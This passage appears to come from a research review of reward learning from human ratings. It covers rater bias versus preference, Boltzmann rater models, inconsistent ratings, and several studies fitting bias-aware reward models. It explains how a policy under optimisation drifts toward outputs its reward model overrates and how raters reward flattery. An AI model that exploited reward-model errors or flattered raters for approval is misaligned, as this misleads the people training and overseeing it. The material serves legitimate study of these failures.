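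Verifiable answers provide the firmest basis for separating bias from preference. When a question has a known answer or a program can be tested, developers can measure correctness without relying on the rating. Wen and colleagues knew which outputs were wrong, so they could identify their evaluators' mistakes. This approach assumes only that raters should prefer correct outputs to incorrect ones. It can't determine how much encouragement a correct answer should contain, and a bias measured on factual questions may be stronger or weaker when people rate advice.

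People constantly judge what others want and when they are acting irrationally, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some normative assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong suggest finding a small set of these assumptions and learning the rest from data.

### When there may be no preference to find

These proposals all assume that a rater has a preference, even if bias obscures it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings express no stable preference. They draw on decades of research in which people answered survey questions without holding an opinion, or constructed a preference on the spot from whatever seemed relevant.

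They tested this idea on two datasets. In PRISM, people score AI responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. They classified the cases by hand:

| Type of response | Share of the 44 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 57% | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
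| Preference constructed on the spot | 32% | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Task confusion or inattention | 9% | A response that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 2% | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The classification is partly a matter of judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues classified cases by whether they could think of a plausible preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges fell into the first group. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the percentages don't apply to PRISM as a whole.

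The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts, deliberately chosen to include many borderline cases. Ghafouri and colleagues present both the 13-point difference between more and less consistent raters and the 18.6% of flipped verdicts as effects of filtering out inconsistent raters, but their detailed results suggest that filtering has smaller effects.

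Removing the less consistent half of the raters would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To get majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (about 11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure seems to combine the two comparisons, which total 28 of 150, or 18.7%.

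The consistency measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Li and colleagues wrote prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones within a theme can look less consistent than someone who condemns the whole topic. Some of the 13-point difference may reflect these two ways of judging rather than unstable preferences.

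Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same dataset as evidence of different values. They found that models predicted harm ratings better when tailored to individual raters, although raters' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation. Both interpretations could be partly right, since people can hold different values and apply them unevenly.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that random utility models, the family that includes the Boltzmann formula, often handle constructed preferences well. They regard choosing A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. In a Bradley-Terry model, this preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1.

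They object that the same models cannot distinguish such a preference from the absence of any preference. If half the ratings in a comparison were coin flips, a true gap of 1 would appear as 0.47. They also object that the models cannot distinguish it from variation that follows wording or order, which they say a reward model should not learn. Deciding what a reward model should not learn again requires a normative assumption.

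To find unstable ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5–8% of items twice, which would add about 5% to the cost of a typical project. They note that consistency checks cannot detect raters who interpret a word like "helpful" differently but apply their interpretation reliably. The checks would also miss a rater who always gives flattery a bonus of 1.5, because that rater's answers would be as stable as those of someone who sincerely valued encouragement.

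## Attempts to fit bias-aware models, and the errors that remain

Researchers cannot separate bias from preference using ratings alone, so to fit a bias-aware model they have to add assumptions about how people err. Some specify a bias completely, while others train a neural network with almost no built-in psychological assumptions.

Most of the experiments use inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations, in which a real or simulated person carries out a task. Simple grids and games let researchers set the true reward and check whether the algorithm recovers it.

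### When the type of bias is known

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) model each bias by changing one part of the Bellman update, a standard rule for planning several steps ahead. The rule values a position by finding the move with the best combination of immediate reward and expected later reward. Giving later rewards too little weight, for instance, models a myopic person, and inflating the chances of good outcomes models an optimist.

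The researchers simulated people with each bias and gave the algorithm the correct model of them. With enough data, the algorithm learned more about the reward from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias type except one based on prospect theory.

Bias can make a person's reward easier to infer because it makes their behaviour depend on more of the reward. In one grid, a rational person walks around a hole towards the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A myopic person who plans only five moves ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1. An algorithm that models the myopia can therefore infer from the person's path whether the smaller reward is worth 1 or nothing.

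Random errors can be informative. A perfect rater always chooses the better of two answers, whether the reward gap is 0.1 or 3 points, so their choices show only which answer is better. A Boltzmann rater with β = 1 chooses the better answer 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 points and 95% of the time when it is 3, so how often they choose it also shows the size of the gap.

These gains require an approximately correct model of people's biases. When the algorithm treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

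In the short-story example, the flattering answer's true reward is 1 point lower than the honest answer's, but raters give a bonus of 1.5 for agreement, so their choices put the flattering answer 0.5 points ahead. If a developer subtracts any amount between 0 and 3 from the flattering answer's learned reward, the learned gap moves closer to the true one, and any amount above 0.5 ranks the honest answer first. However, if raters are unbiased, subtracting 1.5 creates an error as large as the one it was meant to remove.

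Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, so their results show how much a correct bias model would help, but not whether anyone could obtain one.

### People who misunderstand the task

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) studied one type of bias, false beliefs, in a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly undergraduates. Participants helped a character called Elfie plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. Everyone had the same goal, but some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. They never saw Elfie walk, so they could not check what they had read.

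Participants then chose between routes, dragged routes to correct them and placed obstacles to force a new plan. Those who had read about slippery ground favoured routes better suited to it. Their feedback shifted by about one standard deviation, with no detectable difference between the three kinds of feedback.

Participants' estimates of the risk of slipping accounted for just over half of the shift on grassy maps and about a third on icy ones. The rest could reflect beliefs that the question didn't measure, or participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

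If people avoid a short route because they are cautious about the ground, an algorithm that assumes they know the ground's true condition would wrongly infer that they dislike short routes. Shaheen and colleagues cite Gong and Zhang's method, which estimates beliefs and rewards together. Gong and Zhang found that ignoring false beliefs can lead an algorithm to infer the opposite of what someone wants.

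The trial did not fit a reward model, and its instructions were much blunter than most real misunderstandings. But it supports the premise of Lang and Forré's proposal to model what raters believe, and it suggests that switching from comparisons to corrections would not remove the problem.

### Assuming only that people are consistent

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* assumes only that people tend to repeat their mistakes, and needs no theory of why they make them. Suppose someone wants the shortest route to work but takes a longer one four days in a row. The standard Boltzmann model treats each day as a new choice, so it still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day.

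The paper applies the Boltzmann formula to a person's whole policy, meaning their complete set of habits:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

Each observed action makes the policies that include it more likely, so after four days the model predicts the longer route. Nobody can list every possible policy, so the paper trains a neural network to generate a variety of good ones.

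The test used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. The standard Boltzmann model predicted players' moves no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other players, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

Applied to ratings, such a model could detect that a rater keeps choosing flattering answers and predict that they will continue. But in Overcooked, the model was given the players' goal. If the reward were unknown, a commuter who always took the longer route might be doing so out of bad habit or because they liked the view. The paper leaves reward inference to future work.

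### Fitting a single number

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, keep the ordinary Boltzmann formula and fit only β. They ask a person to pursue a known reward, then find the β that makes the person's feedback most likely. They used four such rewards for calibration, with five pieces of feedback for each.

When simulated Boltzmann-rational people made many mistakes, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one and much better than the default of 1. Most of the benefit came from avoiding a β that was too high. If someone chooses an option g points worse than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β × g). Raising β therefore makes each mistake count much more heavily against the true reward.

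Suppose answer A is one point better than B, but a developer thinks A is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse. A rater with a β of 0.5 gives five independent ratings. About 28% of the time, most of those ratings favour B. If exactly three do, a developer who assumes the correct β becomes 62% confident that B is better, while one who assumes a β of 3 becomes 95% confident.

Underestimating β does less damage than overestimating it, because it mainly makes the developer slower to reach a conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

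In simulations of biased people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations by those who were myopic or who focused on the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimism or pessimism, and it often did much worse than using the true bias model.

The best β for an optimist varied from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on one reward did not suit others. For people with severe myopia, β was stable and the model described their behaviour well. But it fit about equally well under many different rewards, so the algorithm could not identify the correct one.

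In a study with seven people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by making the controls sometimes slip. It made little difference for comparisons, where people chose almost optimally. This kind of calibration also requires people to pursue an assigned reward as they would their own, which is easier to arrange in a grid game than when they are rating advice about a short story.

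### Letting a network learn the bias

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how a demonstrator turns rewards into moves. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids, some biased, some noisy and some both, and used 8,000 demonstrations of each.

The network still needed a way to distinguish bias from preference. In one version, the researchers gave the algorithm the true reward for 7,000 of the demonstrations. In another, they gave it no rewards but first trained its network to imitate an optimal planner, assuming that people are close to rational. They scored each method by how much true reward a planner could earn using the inferred rewards.

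| What the algorithm used | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumption that people are optimal | 67% |
| Assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned bias, with some known rewards | 90% |
| Learned bias, starting from optimal planning | 85–86% |
| Learned bias, with neither | −4% to 3% |

The last row shows the result expected from the impossibility argument. Without an assumption to separate bias from reward, the network learned a bias and a reward that explained the behaviour but were useless for planning.

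Learning the bias also had a drawback, because the network could plan only approximately. When the demonstrator was optimal, an algorithm with an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the two working versions of the network earned 86.9% and 86.2%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

Their detailed results are more mixed. The exact planner also did best for all five kinds of demonstrator that were biased but not noisy. With noise added, its score fell below 50% for four of the six kinds, and it averaged only 72% across all 12.

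The experiment also shows that predicting people is very different from learning what they want. The researchers moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves. Many positions had several equally good moves, which made high accuracy difficult. The exact planner got only 26% right, although it had inferred a nearly perfect reward. One of the networks without any assumption got 72% right, more than any other method, although its inferred reward earned just 3% of the maximum.

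Someone who needs only predictions can leave out the reward and fit a flexible network directly to people's choices, as Dezfouli and colleagues did. However, the adversary they trained against this network worked less well on new people than on the network itself.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* warns that imitation networks need extensive data from the setting where developers will use them and may not transfer to another. This is a particular problem when training an AI system, because the policy keeps changing what raters see.

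### How model errors become reward errors

No model will match people exactly, so developers need to know how much an error in the model distorts the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between people's real behaviour and the behaviour it predicts, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

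| | Discouraging result | Encouraging result |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the model of the person | As small as you like, in every situation | Averaged over the situations the person encounters |
| Error in the reward | More than half the largest possible squared distance | On average, at most 2/c times the model error |
| Main conditions | Continuous actions and a specially constructed bias | Strong log-concavity, and data that identify the reward |

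Hong and colleagues get their discouraging result by constructing, for a given dataset, a hypothetical person who misleads the algorithm. Under certain rewards, this person strongly favours actions close to those in the dataset, but the range of favoured actions is so narrow that their overall behaviour still nearly matches the assumed model. The algorithm is given only those actions, so it infers a reward very different from the true one. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

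The encouraging result requires the logarithm of each choice's probability to curve downwards, by at least an amount c, as the reward parameters vary. Roughly, this excludes people whose preferences reverse for no good reason, such as someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Many simulated biases meet the condition, but the paper gives a simple navigation problem that violates it.

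Model error and squared reward error are also roughly proportional for a presentation bonus. For the two answers in the short-story example, a bonus of 1.5 produces a model error of 0.27 and a squared reward error of 2.25. Reducing the bonus to 0.15 shrinks both errors by a factor of roughly 100, to about 0.0023 and 0.0225.

Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Players often crashed because they failed to allow for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then gradually changed the assumed model of human behaviour from near-optimal play towards that network. The inferred reward improved as the assumed model became more accurate. However, the test treated the network as the true model of human behaviour, so it did not account for the network's errors in imitating people.

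### When a policy searches for the errors

Neither result shows how well a policy will perform when it optimises the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues explain that they could not bound this performance without knowing the policy's environment, because some environments greatly amplify small reward errors.

Unlike the discouraging construction, a policy in training cannot design its raters' biases. But it chooses its outputs, and training pushes it towards those the reward model overrates. A guarantee about average error can therefore fail to protect against errors on those outputs, which are the errors that matter most.

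Suppose 1,000 answers have the same true reward. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly and overrates the other by 5 points, so the mean squared error is only 0.025. A policy that initially gives every answer the same probability produces the overrated one 0.1% of the time. Optimisation raises this to 13% at η = 1 and 96% at η = 2.

The average error is more informative if the policy stays close to the outputs that people rated. A reward with few parameters can also be safer, because small errors in those parameters may cause only small errors in every output's score. This is not guaranteed for neural reward models, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may not vary smoothly with their parameters.

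Collecting new ratings as the policy changes can correct the reward model's score for an answer it overrated by chance, but not for one that the raters themselves overrate.

### Lowering β one rating at a time

Horter and colleagues went further than the studies of grids and games by training a language model on the reward they fitted. An AI judge estimated the probability, D, that each rating reflected a cognitive bias, and the algorithm gave that rating its own β:

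β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

Ratings that the judge considers unbiased get a β near 1, and suspect ratings get a β near 0. The threshold θ sets where β begins to fall substantially, and k sets how sharply it falls.

The main test used multiple-choice questions covering 29 cognitive biases. For each question, the researchers paired an unbiased answer with a biased one and simulated the raters' choices. The table shows how often the trained models gave the unbiased answer. Before training, the model gave it 42.4% of the time.

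| Simulated ratings favouring the biased answer | Fixed β of 1 | β set for each rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The fixed-β model scored only about 2% because three quarters of the ratings it learned from favoured the wrong answer. The improvement over the untrained model, from 42.4% to 67.6%, is therefore a better indication of what the method can add than the gap between 67.6% and about 2%.

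Other fixed values of β did no better, because a global β only rescales the reward and leaves the biased answer ranked first. If that answer wins 75% of comparisons, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises its lead from 1.1 to 11 points, which has the same effect on the policy as a tenfold increase in η.

(The single β in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues mattered because their algorithm had only a few choices to learn from and considered rewards on a fixed scale. There, β determined how much to trust each choice.)

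Giving ratings separate values of β can reverse the ranking of two answers. If the biased answer wins three times in four, the unbiased answer still ranks higher when the ratings that favor it have a β more than three times as high as the others. For example, one rating with a β of 0.9 outweighs three with a β of 0.1.

The information that reverses the order comes from the judge, not the raters. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to identify where the judge was systematically wrong and reverse its verdicts. They then chose θ and k using validation questions with known answers. Each of these steps relies on an outside judgment of the right answer.

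The method therefore depends on the judge's accuracy. Across biases, that accuracy and the size of the gain had a rank correlation of 0.84. Where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the trained model scored over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four biases where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

On the validation questions, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. Training a model directly on the judge's verdicts, for comparison, would show how much the human ratings contribute.

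Multiple-choice questions about probability have answers that a judge can get right or wrong. In the short-story example, raters choose flattery 62% of the time, so the honest answer would score higher only if the ratings favoring it had a β more than about 1.65 times that of the others. A judge that treats agreement as a bias could easily assign β values that far apart, while one that thinks writers value encouragement would not adjust the ratings.

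Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model override people's explicit choices risks being paternalistic. They defend the method by arguing that it reinterprets choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. That defence is stronger for errors about probability than for a preference for kind words.

### Changing how people rate

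Developers could keep the rater model as it is and try to make raters behave more like it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) by asking people to compare short stretches of a vehicle's journey across a grid. The researchers taught everyone the same reward, so they knew what a good journey was worth.

Most algorithms assume that people judge a stretch of a vehicle's route by its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected along it. An alternative is that people judge it by regret, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones available. A detour to collect a coin might have a higher partial return than a direct move towards the goal, but also more regret.

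The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one measure or the other:

- **Showing the measure:** the screen displayed the partial return or regret of each stretch. The three groups, including one that saw neither number, had 39 to 43 people each.
- **Training:** people learned to calculate one of the measures and practised using it. Each group had 10 people.
- **Rewording:** the researchers changed only the question that people answered.

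Showing people either measure brought their choices significantly closer to the matching model, and so did training them. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models and settings. Showing the measure is impractical outside an experiment, because developers would already have to know the reward they were trying to learn.

When people's choices fitted the model more closely, the learned reward was not always better. People trained to use partial return made choices that fitted that model better, but the reward learned from those choices led to comparatively poor performance. Training people to use regret did make the learned reward more likely to lead to near-optimal driving.

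People trained on partial return in the vehicle game also followed it more closely than untrained people when they rated a spaceship's journeys in a new game, but people trained on regret did not follow regret more closely. The researchers suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a new game tired the regret group, whose members reported more trouble focusing. Trying to reduce one kind of misspecification may therefore increase another.

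These interventions mainly concern tasks with several steps. In ordinary RLHF, people usually rate a single response, so partial return and regret differ little. The experiment did not test whether trained raters were less susceptible to flattery or confident wording.

The rating procedure helps determine the rating. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They also cite D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a form of survey design. On that view, ratings are survey measurements, not direct observations of a stable preference, so the rater model includes the question's wording and the instructions to raters.

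Outsiders usually cannot inspect those details. D'Alonzo and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's public reports and product documentation from 2017 onwards and concluded that companies currently disclose too little about RLHF for people with different values to evaluate deployed systems meaningfully. An analyst who does not know what raters were asked can only guess which biases the procedure encouraged.

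### Learning rewards and predicting influence

A reward-learning algorithm uses a rater model to infer what people want, and an analyst can use the same model to predict how their ratings would shift if a policy changed how it presents its output. A model that works for one purpose may not work for the other.

The two readings of the short-story ratings, for instance, predict the same response to flattery and differ only in the reward they infer. Conversely, a developer might learn the correct reward from verified answers but still model raters as Boltzmann-rational, which predicts that flattery has no effect.

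To test predictions of how people will be influenced, researchers need to change what people see in the way an optimiser would and measure how they respond. Most attempts to fit bias-aware models have not done this.

| Study | Whose behaviour or feedback | Checked the inferred reward? | Tested predicted influence on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Simulated people | Yes | No |
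| Shaheen and colleagues | 211 people | No | Partly: changed their beliefs, without an optimiser |
| *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* | Simulated people and Overcooked players | No | No: predicted ordinary play |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Simulated people and 7 real people | Yes | No |
| Shah and colleagues | Simulated people | Yes | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Simulated people and 10 real people | Yes | No |
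| Horter and colleagues | Simulated raters | Yes, through the trained model's answers | No |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | People comparing journeys | Yes | Partly: changed the rating procedure, without an optimiser |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | People playing games | No | Yes |
| Li and Yin | People making AI-assisted decisions | No | Yes |

The most direct tests come from Dezfouli and colleagues and from Li and Yin, because both groups optimised against a fitted model and then tried the result on new people. Neither group trained a policy on ratings or tried to infer what those people wanted.

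A study could test both uses with questions that have verifiable answers. Researchers would fit a rater model to ratings of an untrained policy, use it to predict which presentations would gain approval after training, and collect new ratings of the trained policy's answers. Wen and colleagues had people evaluate answers before and after training and checked them against verified answers, but did not fit a bias-aware model beforehand to predict how the evaluators would be misled.
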